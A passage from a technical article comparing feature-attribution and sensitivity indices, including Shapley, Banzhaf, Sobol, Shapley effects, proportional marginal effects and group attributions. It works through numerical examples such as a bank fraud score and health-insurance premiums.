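The Banzhaf value counts every coalition, but it remedies the zeros only when there are few substitutes. Suppose the bank recorded ten interchangeable login signals instead of three, with the same coalition values otherwise. Each would then have a Shapley value of 2.27 and a Banzhaf value of 0.07. The Banzhaf value is low because a random coalition almost always contains at least one of the other nine signals, so adding the tenth rarely changes anything. The amount's Banzhaf value would be 39.97, and the Banzhaf total would fall to about 41 of the 60 points. These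 Banzhaf values are almost the same as the leave-one-out scores. The Shapley values of the ten login signals would still add up to 22.7 points, because one of those signals comes before the others in every order.

### What each index guarantees

Naudot and colleagues compare the indices on seven principles. Three are the axioms of efficiency, symmetry and null player. A fourth, *weak anonymity*, requires that renaming the players changes nothing except the names attached to the scores. The other three concern explanation more directly:

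- *Success*: unless v is zero for every coalition, at least one player gets a non-zero score.
- *Counterfactuality*: a player's score is positive, zero or negative exactly when v(N) − v(N∖{i}) is.
- *Quantitative counterfactuality*: the score equals that difference.

Their results depend partly on the kind of game. A game is *monotone* if adding a player never lowers v, and *strictly monotone* if adding a player always raises it. The table includes the Owen value, which applies the Shapley rule in two stages to features in known groups.

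| Principle | Leave-one-out | Shapley | Banzhaf | Owen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | no | yes | no | yes |
| Symmetry | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Null player | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Weak anonymity | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Success | strictly monotone games | monotone games | monotone games | monotone games |
| Counterfactuality | yes | strictly monotone games | strictly monotone games | strictly monotone games |
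| Quantitative counterfactuality | yes | no | no | no |

The last row is uninformative because quantitative counterfactuality is the definition of the leave-one-out score. The cases where an index fails the success property are more interesting, because an index that gives every feature a score of zero explains nothing.

Naudot and colleagues apply the Shapley value to the first section's game, in which v is 1 for {x₁} and {x₂, x₃} and 0 otherwise. Feature x₁ gets zero because its gain and loss cancel. Feature x₂ lowers v from 1 to 0 when it joins {x₁} and raises it from 0 to 1 when it joins {x₃}. Both coalitions have a weight of 1/6, so x₂ also gets zero, as does x₃ by the same calculation. Counterfactuality fails too, because removing x₁ from the full coalition raises v from 0 to 1, so x₁ should have a negative score.

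In their three-player example for the Banzhaf value, v is 1 for every coalition of one or two players and 0 for the empty and full coalitions. Each player adds 1 when joining the empty coalition, 0 when joining one other player, and −1 when joining the other two. Each player's Banzhaf value is therefore (1 + 0 + 0 − 1)/4 = 0, even though removing any player from the full coalition would raise v from 0 to 1.

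The Shapley and Banzhaf values are all zero in both of these games, so the games do not distinguish the two indices. v(N) is also 0 in both. Shapley values add up to v(N), so they can all be zero only when the prediction equals its starting level and there is no difference to explain. Banzhaf values need not add up to v(N), so they can all be zero even when there is a difference. For example, suppose v is 1 for coalitions with an odd number of players and 0 for the rest. With three players, v(N) is 1, and each player adds 1 to the empty coalition, subtracts 1 from either single player and adds 1 to the pair. The Banzhaf values are all (1 − 1 − 1 + 1)/4 = 0, while the Shapley values are ⅓ each. A model with strong interactions can therefore produce a high output even though every Banzhaf score is zero.

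Monotone games restore success for Shapley and Banzhaf because contributions are never negative and so cannot cancel. If v is positive for any coalition, adding some player must have raised it, and both indices give every coalition some weight, so that player's score is positive. The leave-one-out score uses only one coalition per player, so it can miss the increase. Redundancy between features is enough to cause this, as in the loan example. The fraud example is monotone, as is any game that assigns 1 to sufficient sets of features and 0 to all other sets.

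Strict monotonicity restores counterfactuality, but rather trivially, because it makes every contribution positive. Every index in the table then gives every feature a positive score, so the signs cannot disagree. A single redundant feature breaks strict monotonicity. In the fraud example, removing L changes nothing, even though its Shapley value is 9.17.

No index can satisfy both efficiency and counterfactuality in every game, so an analyst has to choose between scores that add up to the prediction and scores that match the effect of removal. In the loan example, removing either fact leaves v at 1, so counterfactuality requires both scores to be zero, while efficiency requires them to add up to 1.

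### Choosing other weights

The three weightings belong to a wider family. Barceló, Cominetti and Morgado (2025), in *When is the Computation of a Feature Attribution Method Tractable?*, study indices of the form

$$I_i(v) = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} q_{|S|} \left[ v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S) \right], \qquad \sum_{k=0}^{n-1} \binom{n-1}{k} q_k = 1$$

where the non-negative weight q depends only on the size of the coalition. Game theorists usually call these indices *semivalues*. All of them treat interchangeable players alike and give null players zero.

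A useful subfamily, the *binomial* indices, assumes that each of the other players is present with probability θ, independently of the rest. This gives qₖ = θᵏ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻¹⁻ᵏ. With θ = ½ it is the Banzhaf value. At the extremes, θ = 1 gives the leave-one-out score and θ = 0 gives what each player achieves alone. In the fraud example A's score is 40 − 30(1 − θ)³ and each login signal's is (1 − θ)²(20 + 30θ):

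| θ | A | L, P, V (each) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 20 |
| 0.1 | 18.13 | 18.63 |
| 0.5 | 36.25 | 8.75 |
| 0.9 | 39.97 | 0.47 |
| 1 | 40 | 0 |

The ranking depends on θ. If signals are usually missing, each login signal is worth more than the amount, because it adds more on its own. The lower rows apply to a bank whose data feeds rarely fail. The probabilities can also differ between features. For example, the amount may always be present while the VPN lookup works four times in five. Barceló and colleagues call the resulting scores *Bernoulli* indices. They are semivalues only if the probabilities are equal, but each score is still the expected value with the feature minus the expected value without it. For A's Banzhaf value, that is 53.75 − 17.5 = 36.25.

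The Shapley value is the equally weighted average of the binomial scores over all θ between 0 and 1. A's average is 40 − 30/4 = 32.5, as before. Philip Straffin derived the voting version of the Shapley value from this kind of assumption in 1977. The Banzhaf value therefore suits someone who expects about half of the other features to be present, whereas the Shapley value suits someone who has no idea how many will be. Neither description fits a deployed model that nearly always receives all its inputs, but both indices may still usefully summarize how the model behaves.

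Efficiency singles out the Shapley value within this family, and the proof needs only some counting. Add up the scores of all n players and look at a coalition of k players. Its value enters with a plus sign k times, once for each member that could have joined last, with weight qₖ₋₁. It enters with a minus sign n − k times, once for each outsider that could join next, with weight qₖ. For the total to equal v(N) in every game, these must cancel for every coalition between the empty and the full one:

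$$k\,q_{k-1} = (n-k)\,q_k \quad (1 \le k \le n-1), \qquad n\,q_{n-1} = 1$$

With four players, q₃ must be ¼. Then 3q₂ = q₃ gives q₂ = 1/12, 2q₁ = 2q₂ gives q₁ = 1/12, and q₀ = 3q₁ gives q₀ = ¼. These are the Shapley weights, and they are the only weights that satisfy the equations.

An analyst who insists on efficiency can still leave the Shapley value by treating players differently. *Random-order values* draw the order in which players join from a probability distribution p and average the marginal contributions:

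$$\phi_i(v) = \sum_R p(R) \left[ v(P_i^R \cup \{i\}) - v(P_i^R) \right]$$

As before, Pᵢᴿ is the set of players ahead of i in the order R. Il Idrissi and colleagues call the collection of all such rules the Weber set, after Robert Weber. Every rule in it is efficient, like the fixed-order rule in the first section. A uniform p gives the Shapley value. The uniform distribution has maximum entropy, so it assumes the least about the order.

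The bank has such information, because a customer logs in before making a payment and the login signals are therefore available before the amount. If p allows only orders with A last, A scores 40 and each login signal scores 6.67. If the bank instead screened payments by amount and checked the login afterwards, A would come first and score 10, and each login signal would score 16.67. Both sets of scores add up to 60, but A ranks highest in the first and lowest in the second. An analyst who departs from the uniform distribution therefore has to justify the order with facts about the process. Christopher Frye and colleagues did this in 2020 by restricting the orders to match a known causal structure.

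### Influence without a fixed total

The origin of the Banzhaf value helps explain why it gives up efficiency. *A Method for Evaluating the Distribution of Power in a Committee System*, by Shapley and Martin Shubik (1954), introduced the Shapley–Shubik index, which is the Shapley value for yes-or-no votes. The paper already covered weighted majority games, in which some voters have more votes than others, so Naudot and colleagues are wrong to introduce the Banzhaf value as a generalisation of the index to unequal voting rights. The idea behind the Banzhaf value is also older than the 1954 paper.

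Felsenthal and Machover (2004), in *Voting Power Measurement*, trace the Banzhaf value to Lionel Penrose, a geneticist and psychiatrist who was interested in how nations should vote in a world assembly. In 1946 Penrose measured a voter's power by how far the voter's chance of being on the winning side exceeds one half when everyone else votes at random. He doubled the measure in 1952, which made it identical to the Banzhaf value. Few people noticed his work, and the American lawyer John Banzhaf arrived at the idea independently in a 1965 paper. Banzhaf rejected the Shapley–Shubik index there because he thought its game-theoretic assumptions were unreasonable for a legislature.

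Banzhaf (1968), in *One Man, 3.312 Votes*, defined voting power as the fraction of all voting combinations in which a voter can change the outcome by changing sides. The Shapley–Shubik index instead counts the orderings of voters in which a given voter tips the result, and neither index generalises the other. By 1968 Banzhaf described the two methods as essentially similar, but *Mathematical Properties of the Banzhaf Power Index* (Pradeep Dubey and Shapley, 1979) called them "comparable—but not actually equivalent".

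Penrose's definition applies to features if the bank blocks payments that score 50 or more. In a coalition picked at random from the 16, the presence of A matches the decision to block with probability 15/16, since the only mismatch is A alone. This probability exceeds one half by 7/16, and doubling the excess gives A a Banzhaf value of ⅞. The presence of L matches the decision with probability 9/16, which gives L a value of ⅛.

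Felsenthal and Machover blame much of the later confusion on a failure to distinguish influence from a share in a prize. Shares have to add up to the prize, but influence need not add up to a fixed amount. Suppose one model flags a payment only if three signals are all present, and another flags it if any two of them are. Each signal has a Shapley value of ⅓ in both models, as efficiency and symmetry require. An analyst comparing the models would want to see the difference in Banzhaf values, which are ¼ in the first model and ½ in the second because a single signal changes the outcome more often when two are enough.

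Rescaling Banzhaf values so that they add up to v(N) discards this information. Felsenthal and Machover show that it can even reverse a comparison between games. Suppose one rule requires x₁, x₂ and x₃ and ignores x₄, while a second requires any three of the four. The Banzhaf value of x₁ is ¼ under the first rule and rises to ⅜ under the second. After rescaling to a total of 1, it falls from ⅓ to ¼, because x₄ now has a share. Rescaling preserves the ranking within one game but makes scores from different games hard to compare.

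Patel and colleagues defend the Banzhaf approach on other grounds. They want the score of two features merged into one player to equal the sum of their separate scores, which the Banzhaf value guarantees and the Shapley value does not. They also present Banzhaf-type scores as the coefficients of a polynomial that approximates the model with the smallest squared error, counting every coalition equally. Without interaction terms, the best approximation to the fraud example is

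$$4.375 + 36.25\,a + 8.75\,(l + p + w)$$

where a, l, p and w are 1 if A, L, P and V are present and 0 if not. The Banzhaf total of 62.5 is the rise of this formula from the empty coalition, which it puts at 4.375 instead of 0, to the full one, which it puts at 66.875 instead of 60. Its largest error is for A alone, which it puts at about 41 points when the true value is 10, because a formula with one number per feature cannot express how much the amount depends on the login evidence.

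A bank that has to break a score of 60 into parts for a customer or a regulator cannot use these numbers as they stand, because the amount's 36.25 points and the remaining signals' 26.25 add up to 62.5. The bank can still report that adding the amount raises the score by 36.25 points on average, when each login signal is as likely to be present as absent.

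## Sensitivity analysis: which inputs move the output

The scores so far explain a single payment. An analyst asking about a model's sensitivity may mean its sensitivity for one payment, or may want to know which inputs account for the differences between scores across all payments. The same input can rank high on one question and low on the other.

### One payment or all payments

For one payment, sensitivity analysis measures how the score responds when an input changes. The leave-one-out score gives the response to losing a signal, and the model's slope at the payment's input values gives the response to a small shift in a number. The Shapley value can recover this slope. Borgonovo, Plischke and Rabitti (2024) show in *The many Shapley values for explainable artificial intelligence* that when the baseline is close to the case being explained, a feature's Shapley value is approximately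 the model's slope for that feature times the feature's change from the baseline.

Kumar and colleagues object that, for the product of 100 and 0.1, both inputs get the same score although the output is far more sensitive to the second. Using (100, 0.1) as the baseline, instead of the average output, answers this objection. If both inputs then rise by 0.01, the product rises by 1.001, of which the first input gets 0.001 and the second 1.000.

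For the second question, suppose that one payment in ten has an unusual amount and one in ten shows the three login signals, which always occur together and independently of the amount. Of every 100 payments, 81 have neither and score 0, nine have only the unusual amount and score 10, nine have only the login signals and score 20, and one has both and scores 60. The variance of these scores is 70.1. Knowing only whether the amount is unusual accounts for 22 per cent of it, and knowing only the login evidence accounts for 68 per cent. For the flagged payment, however, the amount had a Shapley value of 32.5, and the three login signals had 27.5 between them. The amount accounts for less of the variance because it adds most when there is login evidence too, and only one payment in 100 has both.

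### Variance as the value of a coalition

The percentages in the bank's example are values of a game. Let Y be the model's output for a random case and X_S the inputs in S:

$$v(S) = \frac{\mathrm{Var}\left(\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X_S]\right)}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}$$

The inner expectation is the best prediction of the output from X_S alone, as in the conditional value function. If that prediction varies a lot across cases, the inputs in S account for much of the output's variation. The value is 0 for the empty coalition and 1 for the full coalition. Knowing more inputs never makes the best prediction worse, so the game is monotone and contributions cannot cancel.

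Three indices of this game are in common use:

- The *first-order Sobol index* of input i is v({i}), the share of variance that i predicts on its own. It is named after Ilya Sobol, who published it in 1993.
- The *total index* is v(N) − v(N∖{i}), the share that remains unpredictable when every input except i is known. This is the leave-one-out score of the game.
- The *Shapley effect* is the Shapley value of the game. Art Owen proposed it in 2014. The Owen value comes from a different Owen, Guillermo.

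Engineers use the first-order and total indices for different decisions. If they can measure only one uncertain input more precisely, they should choose the one with the highest first-order index, because learning it removes the most variance on average. If they want to simplify a model, they should look for inputs with a total index near zero, because the other inputs already determine the output.

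### Independent inputs

When the inputs are independent, the output's variance splits into non-negative pieces: one for each input alone, one for the interaction of each pair, and so on up to the interaction of all inputs. An input's first-order index counts only its own piece, while its total index counts every piece that involves it. Its Shapley effect counts the same pieces as the total index, but includes only 1/k of a piece that k inputs share, so it lies between the other two. *Computing Shapley Effects for Sensitivity Analysis* (Plischke, Rabitti and Borgonovo, 2020) gives a tighter upper bound, the midpoint of the first-order and total indices, since an input never gets more than half of a shared piece.

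If Y = X₁ + X₂X₃, where the inputs are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, then Y has variance 2, half from X₁ and half from the product X₂X₃.

| Input | First-order index | Shapley effect | Total index |
|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| X₂ | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| X₃ | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Sum | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |

X₂ has a first-order index of 0 because X₃ averages zero, so the expected product is zero whatever the value of X₂. An engineer who therefore fixed X₂ at its mean would remove the product from the model and lose half the variance. The total index of 0.5 reflects this loss. Unlike the Shapley effects, the total indices cannot serve as shares of the variance, because they count the product twice, once for each of its factors.

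The choice can also change which input comes first. A standard test case, the Ishigami function, is

$$Y = \sin(X_1)\left(1 + \tfrac{1}{10}X_3^4\right) + 7\sin^2(X_2)$$

with independent inputs spread evenly between −π and π. From the values that Plischke and colleagues give, X₁ has a first-order index of 0.31 and a total index of 0.56, while X₂ interacts with nothing and scores 0.44 on both. X₂ therefore ranks first by what it predicts alone, and X₁ by what would remain unpredictable without it. The Shapley effects are almost tied, at 0.436 and 0.442. Reporting only the Shapley effects would hide the fact that a quarter of the variance comes from the interaction of X₁ and X₃. Plischke and colleagues themselves see a need for Shapley effects only when the first-order and total indices are far apart or the inputs are dependent.

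All three indices measure variation in the expected output, but an input can matter in other ways. In Y = X₁ + X₂X₃, learning that X₂ is 3 leaves the expected output at 0 but raises the output's variance from 2 to 10, which a risk manager would want to know. *A Review and Comparison of Different Sensitivity Analysis Techniques in Practice* (2025) describes an alternative, the delta index, which compares the whole probability distribution of the output with and without knowledge of the input. X₂ would have a positive delta index even though its first-order Sobol index is zero.

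### Correlated inputs

The variance no longer splits into separate pieces when the inputs are correlated. The game still exists, and so do its indices, but they behave differently. Take again the model Y = X₁ + X₂ with an unused third input, X₃. X₃ has a correlation of 0.9 with X₁, X₂ is independent of both, and all three inputs are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The coalition values are

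| Coalition | v |
|---|---|
| {X₁} | 0.5 |
| {X₂} | 0.5 |
| {X₃} | 0.405 |
| {X₁, X₂} | 1 |
| {X₁, X₃} | 0.5 |
| {X₂, X₃} | 0.905 |
| {X₁, X₂, X₃} | 1 |

The variance of X₁ is half of the total, and X₃ predicts 0.9² = 81 per cent of it, so v({X₃}) = 0.5 × 0.81 = 0.405. X₃ adds the same amount to {X₂} but nothing to a coalition that already contains X₁, so its Shapley effect is 1/3 × 0.405 + 1/6 × 0.405 = 0.2025. The last column below shows the index of Herin and colleagues, which is introduced later.

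| Input | First-order index | Total index | Shapley effect | Proportional marginal effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ | 0.5 | 0.095 | 0.2975 | 0.5 |
| X₂ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| X₃ | 0.405 | 0 | 0.2025 | 0 |
| Sum | 1.405 | 0.595 | 1 | 1 |

When inputs are independent, the total index is never below the first-order index, but here it is for X₁ and X₃. The first-order index of X₃ includes everything X₃ reveals about X₁, while its total index excludes that information because X₁ is already known. A first-order index well above the total index is therefore a sign of redundancy, and a large gap in the other direction is a sign of interaction.

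A Shapley effect alone does not show whether an input's share comes from interaction or correlation. X₂ in the product model got 0.25 purely through interaction, and X₃ here gets 0.2025 purely through correlation. *Coupled unbiased MCMC for estimating Shapley effects under dependent inputs* (2026) and *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026) both acknowledge this limitation. The simplest remedy is to report the first-order and total indices alongside the Shapley effect.

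Some statisticians would drop the Shapley effects altogether. *Feature Importance* (2023), by Isabella Verdinelli and Larry Wasserman, compares Shapley values with LOCO ("leave out covariates"), which for squared error is the total index before division by the variance. They conclude that Shapley values are much more complicated, require much more computation, and offer little beyond LOCO. That is fair when deciding whether to drop one input, but too strong in general, because both Sobol indices can miss an input's importance when interaction and redundancy occur together.

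Suppose Y = X₁X₂, where X₁ and X₂ are independent with mean zero, and X₃ is an exact copy of X₁. X₁ and X₃ each have a first-order index of 0, because neither predicts anything alone, and a total index of 0, because removing one loses nothing while the other remains. Yet predicting Y requires at least one of them. Their Shapley effects are 1/6 each, and X₂ gets 2/3. Their effects are positive because the Shapley effect also covers the coalition {X₂}, to which either adds the full variance. *Disentangled Feature Importance* (2025) writes the Shapley value more generally as a weighted average of LOCO scores over all smaller models, and in this example X₁ has a positive score only in the smaller models. When inputs are dependent, the Shapley effect therefore need not lie between the first-order and total Sobol indices.

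### Proportional marginal effects

Shapley indices can give credit to an input that a linear model doesn't use, which engineers call "Shapley's joke". *Proportional marginal effects for global sensitivity analysis* (Herin, Il Idrissi and colleagues, 2022) introduces an index that gives such an input no credit and whose shares still add up to 1.

Their index is a random-order value, but it is easiest to follow in terms of removal. All inputs start out present and leave one at a time, and each scores the share of variance that disappears when it leaves. Write w(A) = v(N) − v(N∖A) for the share lost once the set A has gone. If every order of leaving were equally likely, the scores would be the Shapley effects again. Herin and colleagues instead give an order R the probability

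$$p(R) \propto \prod_{k=1}^{n} \frac{1}{w(R_k)}$$

where R_k is the set of the first k inputs to leave. Orders in which the losses stay small for longer get more weight.

In the example with X₃ unused, w({X₃}) = 0, so the formula would divide by zero. The index replaces the zero with a tiny number and lets that number shrink toward zero, which shifts all the weight to the orders where X₃ is removed first. Removing X₃ loses nothing, so it scores 0. Once it is gone, X₁ has no stand-in, so removing X₁ and removing X₂ each lose 0.5. Herin and colleagues prove that whenever no input is an exact function of the others, the inputs that the model can do without score zero and all the others score above zero.

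The proportional marginal effect is also close to zero for inputs that the model barely uses. In *Measuring Variable Importance Using Proportional Inclusive Marginal Effects*, Cho and Joseph (2026) add 0.001·X₃ to the model and keep the correlation at 0.9. The Shapley effect of X₃ is 0.2028, while its proportional marginal effect is 0.0000005.

The proviso about exact functions matters, though. Let Y = X₁ + 2X₂ + X₃, where X₁ is independent of the others and the correlation between X₂ and X₃ approaches 1. The Shapley effects of X₂ and X₃ both approach 0.45. Their proportional marginal effects approach 0.72 and 0.18, because X₂ has the larger coefficient. At a correlation of exactly 1, the proportional marginal effects jump to 0.45 each, because 2X₂ + X₃ then equals both 3X₂ and 3X₃, and it is impossible to tell from the joint distribution of inputs and output which formula the model contains.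 In the fraud data, the three login signals always occur together, so proportional marginal effects could not show that the model uses the foreign IP address and not the other two. The jump also means that the scores of two nearly identical inputs depend on very small differences in the data.

Proportional marginal effects can differ from Shapley effects even when the inputs are uncorrelated. For Y = X₁ + X₁X₂ with independent inputs of mean 0 and variance 1, the Shapley effects are 0.75 and 0.25, because the two inputs share the interaction equally. The proportional marginal effects are ⅔ and ⅓, in proportion to the total indices of 1 and 0.5. Both inputs affect the output and they are independent, so the difference does not reflect an error in either index.

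Herin and colleagues' own application shows a further difficulty, which comes from estimation. They simulated 2,000 positions of a robot arm with four segments and computed the distance from its end to the shoulder. The inputs are four strongly correlated angles and four lengths, with each segment shorter than the one before. Both indices rank the first length highest, with a Shapley effect of 35 per cent and a proportional marginal effect of 48 per cent. They disagree on some lower ranks. Under the proportional marginal effect, the third length falls from fourth place to seventh, and the second angle rises from third to second.

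The first angle only turns the whole arm around the shoulder, which leaves the distance unchanged, so its true proportional marginal effect is 0. The estimate was 4.9 per cent, higher than for two of the lengths, which do affect the distance. Herin and colleagues find it reassuring that no input scores zero, since every input appears in the formula, but the first angle should score zero. An input with no effect is guaranteed a score of zero when the coalition values are exact, but the estimates from 2,000 cases did not preserve this.

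Cho and Joseph address this problem, which is worse for real data because random noise in the output makes every input's estimated total index positive. Their method selects the inputs that improve predictions by more than sampling error would explain, then computes proportional marginal effects for those inputs and assigns zero to the rest. They compared the selection step with four other selection methods on a function that uses five of 100 inputs, with samples of 100 to 2,000 cases. Their step selected exactly the right five inputs more often than the other methods in all three versions of the test. In the hardest-looking version, each of the five was correlated with an unused input, but only at about 0.5, far below the 0.9 in the example above. The method also assumes that only one smallest set of inputs predicts the output fully, which rules out exact copies.

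### Is credit to an unused input an error?

The Shapley effect of X₃ is misleading for someone who wants to change the output. Changing X₃ alone does not change Y = X₁ + X₂, so an engineer who spent a fifth of the budget on controlling X₃ because of its Shapley effect would waste that money.

If the sensor for X₁ failed, X₃ would still predict 40.5 per cent of the variance in the output, so it has value for prediction. The first-order index of 0.405 describes this situation, rather than the Shapley effect of 0.2025. When the sensor for X₁ works, X₃ adds nothing to the prediction, and its total index is zero. The Shapley effect averages over both situations, so it suits someone who does not know which other inputs will be available. This is a narrower reason for using the Shapley effect than saying that X₃ carries information about the output.

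Herin and colleagues regard Shapley effects and proportional marginal effects as complementary. An analyst who knows neither the formula nor the correlations, but finds a Shapley effect of 0.2 and a proportional marginal effect of 0 for the same input, can conclude that the input is unnecessary to the model but related to inputs that are necessary. The simpler first-order and total indices, 0.405 and 0, support the same conclusion. Unlike these indices, the proportional marginal effects also divide the variance between X₁ and X₂, ignoring X₃.

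Changing the value function can also remove the credit given to X₃. If the analyst draws the inputs independently of each other, X₃ carries no information about X₁ and becomes a null player, so the Shapley effects are 0.5, 0.5 and 0. However, as noted for the marginal value function, some of the resulting input combinations never occur in practice. Il Idrissi and colleagues recommend choosing the quantity to be explained first, then a value function that equals this quantity for the full coalition, and finally the index. For variance, they consider the Shapley value insightful when inputs are independent, and proportional values helpful for finding spurious inputs.

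### From one policyholder to a portfolio

Borgonovo and colleagues connect local and global scores through a hierarchy of value functions. They call the middle level "glocal" because it measures one case against the whole population.

| Level | v(S) | What the scores explain |
|---|---|---|
| Local | $f(x_S, x'_{\bar S}) - f(x')$ | the difference between two predictions |
| Glocal | $\mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S] - \mathbb{E}[f(X)]$ | how far one prediction lies from the average, and in which direction |
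| Glocal | $\left(\mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S] - \mathbb{E}[f(X)]\right)^2$ | how far it lies from the average, squared |
| Global | $\mathrm{Var}(\mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid X_S])$ | the variance of all predictions |

Averaging the squared version over all cases gives the global one exactly. For every coalition, the average squared deviation is the variance, so by additivity the average of each feature's Shapley values is its Shapley effect, before division by the total variance. Without the square, positive and negative deviations cancel and every feature averages zero. Practitioners often avoid this by averaging absolute SHAP scores. Borgonovo and colleagues consider that somewhat ad hoc, since one could equally take the largest score or a high percentile, and they recommend checking the result against an index designed for the whole dataset.

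The hierarchy was applied to 986 health-insurance policies, each with ten features, such as age, weight, chronic diseases, organ transplants and a family history of cancer. A small neural network, trained on three quarters of the records, predicts the premium and explains 93 per cent of its variance in the training data and 80 per cent in the rest.

At the local level, Borgonovo and colleagues first compared the policyholders with the lowest and highest premiums at each age. Above age 30, a transplant was the main reason for the gap, and above 50, weight came second. At younger ages, chronic disease mattered more. They then compared every policyholder with an average one. Age lowered the premium for people under 30 and raised it for people over 50. A transplant raised premiums the most at every age. The second-largest increase came from a family history of cancer between ages 18 and 24, and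 from chronic disease between 25 and 33.

Age has the largest Shapley effect across the whole portfolio, but transplants have the largest effect among policyholders aged 30 to 40. This is probably because people in this group are close to the average age, so knowing their age changes the expected premium very little. An insurer who looked only at the overall ranking would misjudge what drives premiums for this group. Borgonovo and colleagues found a similar pattern when they estimated the squared scores from the data without the network, which suggests the pattern does not come from the network alone.

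The *policyholder* can use the local scores to see which traits raised the premium, and to judge whether those traits seem a fair basis for it and whether anything can be done about them. Borgonovo and colleagues give the example of a person over 50 who decides to lose weight. The score for weight is a poor guide to how much that person would save, because it describes the difference from the cheapest policyholder of the same age, who may weigh far less, and averages over cases in which other traits change too. Running the model again with a realistic lower weight would give a better estimate.

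The *regulator* can scan the glocal scores across many policyholders for signs of discrimination, such as a large score for race or gender, though this dataset includes neither. In a case like redlining, where the model does not use race, proportional marginal effects would give race a score of zero unless the other features determine it exactly. This property is attractive to an engineer, but it makes proportional marginal effects unsuitable for this audit.

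The *insurer* can use the global effects to compare portfolios that it had assumed to be alike, and the glocal ones to find groups whose risk differs from that of similar customers. Borgonovo and colleagues also suggest that the insurer could ignore the least important feature and so form larger, more stable rating classes. The total index directly measures how much variance would be lost by dropping a feature, but a small Shapley effect also limits that loss. With n features, the Shapley effect gives a weight of 1/n to the feature's contribution when all the others are already included, which is the total index. No contribution is negative, so the total index is at most n times the Shapley effect. With ten features, a Shapley effect of 0.01 therefore guarantees that dropping the feature loses no more than 10 per cent of the variance. This guarantee covers only one feature at a time. In the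 model Y = X₁X₂ with X₃ as a copy of X₁, the insurer could drop either X₁ or X₃ without losing any variance, but would lose all of it by dropping both.

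## The contribution of a group as a whole

An insurer that wants to know what X₁ and its copy X₃ together contribute to Y = X₁X₂ could add their Shapley effects. The pair would get 1/6 + 1/6 = 1/3 of the variance and X₂ would get 2/3, although X₂ and one of the pair are equally necessary to determine Y. If the insurer instead treats X₁ and X₃ as one player, the game has two players. Neither explains any variance alone, so each gets ½.

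### Groups as players

The analyst first fixes a partition 𝒫, a division of the players into non-overlapping groups. In the *merged game*, also called the quotient game, each group joins or stays out as a single player. A coalition T of groups has the same value as all of their members together in the original game:

$$v^{\mathcal P}(T) = v\Big(\bigcup_{G \in T} G\Big)$$

Any index for single players can then score the groups. With m groups, the *set-based Shapley value* of group G is

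$$\phi_G(v^{\mathcal P}) = \sum_{T \subseteq \mathcal P \setminus \{G\}} \frac{|T|!\,(m-|T|-1)!}{m!}\left[v^{\mathcal P}(T \cup \{G\}) - v^{\mathcal P}(T)\right]$$

The *set-based Banzhaf value* has the same terms, each weighted by 1/2ᵐ⁻¹. Naudot and colleagues prove that each index satisfies the same principles for groups as for single features, so set-based Shapley values still add up to v(N).

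In the fraud example, merging the three login signals leaves two players. The amount alone is worth 10, the login group alone 20, and both together 60. The amount adds 10 if it joins first and 40 if it joins second, so its Shapley value is 25. The login group adds 20 if it joins first and 50 if it joins second, so its Shapley value is 35. When the login signals were separate players, their Shapley values summed to 27.5 and the amount's was 32.5, so merging them moves the login signals ahead of the amount.

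| | Amount | Login signals |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of separate Shapley values | 32.5 | 27.5 |
| Shapley values of the merged game | 25 | 35 |

A given set of signals produces the same model output in both calculations, but the amount joins first, when it adds only 10 points, more often in one than in the other. It joins first in a quarter of the orders when the three login signals are separate players, making four in total, and in half of the orders when they are grouped into one player, making two.

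The 30-point bonus for combining the amount with login evidence accounts for the whole difference. The login signals get 7.5 points of it as separate players and 15 points as one player. In Borgonovo and colleagues' formulation, the Shapley value splits each joint effect equally among the players involved. In any game, therefore, merging a group's members into one player changes the group's share of effects that also involve other groups, but not the total it gets from effects among its own members.

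The merged score of 35 is the midpoint between the 20 that the login signals achieve without the amount and the 50 that the bank loses by removing them all. This score suits a bank that runs its login checks as one service that is either on or off. With only two players, the Banzhaf value is the same average, so it also gives 35 for the login group and 25 for the amount. Merging also fixes the leave-one-out scores, which were zero for each login signal. The login group now scores 50, against 40 for the amount.

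### Which features to merge

Suppose the bank merges only the foreign IP address (P) and the location mismatch (L), perhaps because both concern where the customer is, and leaves the VPN (V) as a separate player.

| Players | Amount | Login signals | Login total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, L, P, V | 32.5 | 9.17 each | 27.5 |
| A, {L, P}, V | 30 | 15 for the pair, 15 for V | 30 |
| A, {L, P, V} | 25 | 35 for the group | 35 |

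The pair gets 15 points, less than the total of 18.33 that L and P had as separate players. Merging all three signals raised their total, so merging can change a score in either direction. With L and P merged, the amount now comes first in a third of the orders, which raises the login total from 27.5 to 30. But the first login player to join gets all of this credit, and the chance that this is L or P falls from two in three to one in two. V, which isn't part of the merger, gains the most, rising from 9.17 to 15.

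If the bank instead merges A and L, which reinforce each other, their combined score rises from 41.67 to 46.67, and P and V get 6.67 each. If it also merges P and V, the scores become 50 for A and L and 10 for P and V. This last partition would make sense if the bank drew A and L from its own records and bought P and V from an outside supplier. The score of 10 would then measure the contribution of the supplier's data, averaged over the cases with and without the bank's own data. It would be a poor measure of login evidence in general, because L is in the other group.

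Naudot and colleagues advise merging features only if people would naturally interpret or remove them together. They also warn against comparing scores from different partitions. If V's score rises from 9.17 to 15 between partitions, an analyst cannot infer that the VPN signal has become more important, since the model and the payment are the same. Comparisons within one partition remain valid, so an analyst who wants to compare models, or the same model over time, should keep the partition fixed.

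### Merging two features under the Banzhaf value

The Banzhaf value seems to avoid this problem. L and P have Banzhaf values of 8.75 each, and when merged they score 17.5, the sum of the two. Patel and colleagues make this property an axiom because they do not want an explanation to depend on how software divides the input. One program may read "isn't" as a single word and another as "is" and "n't". With the Banzhaf value, the scores of the two parts always add up to the score of the whole word.

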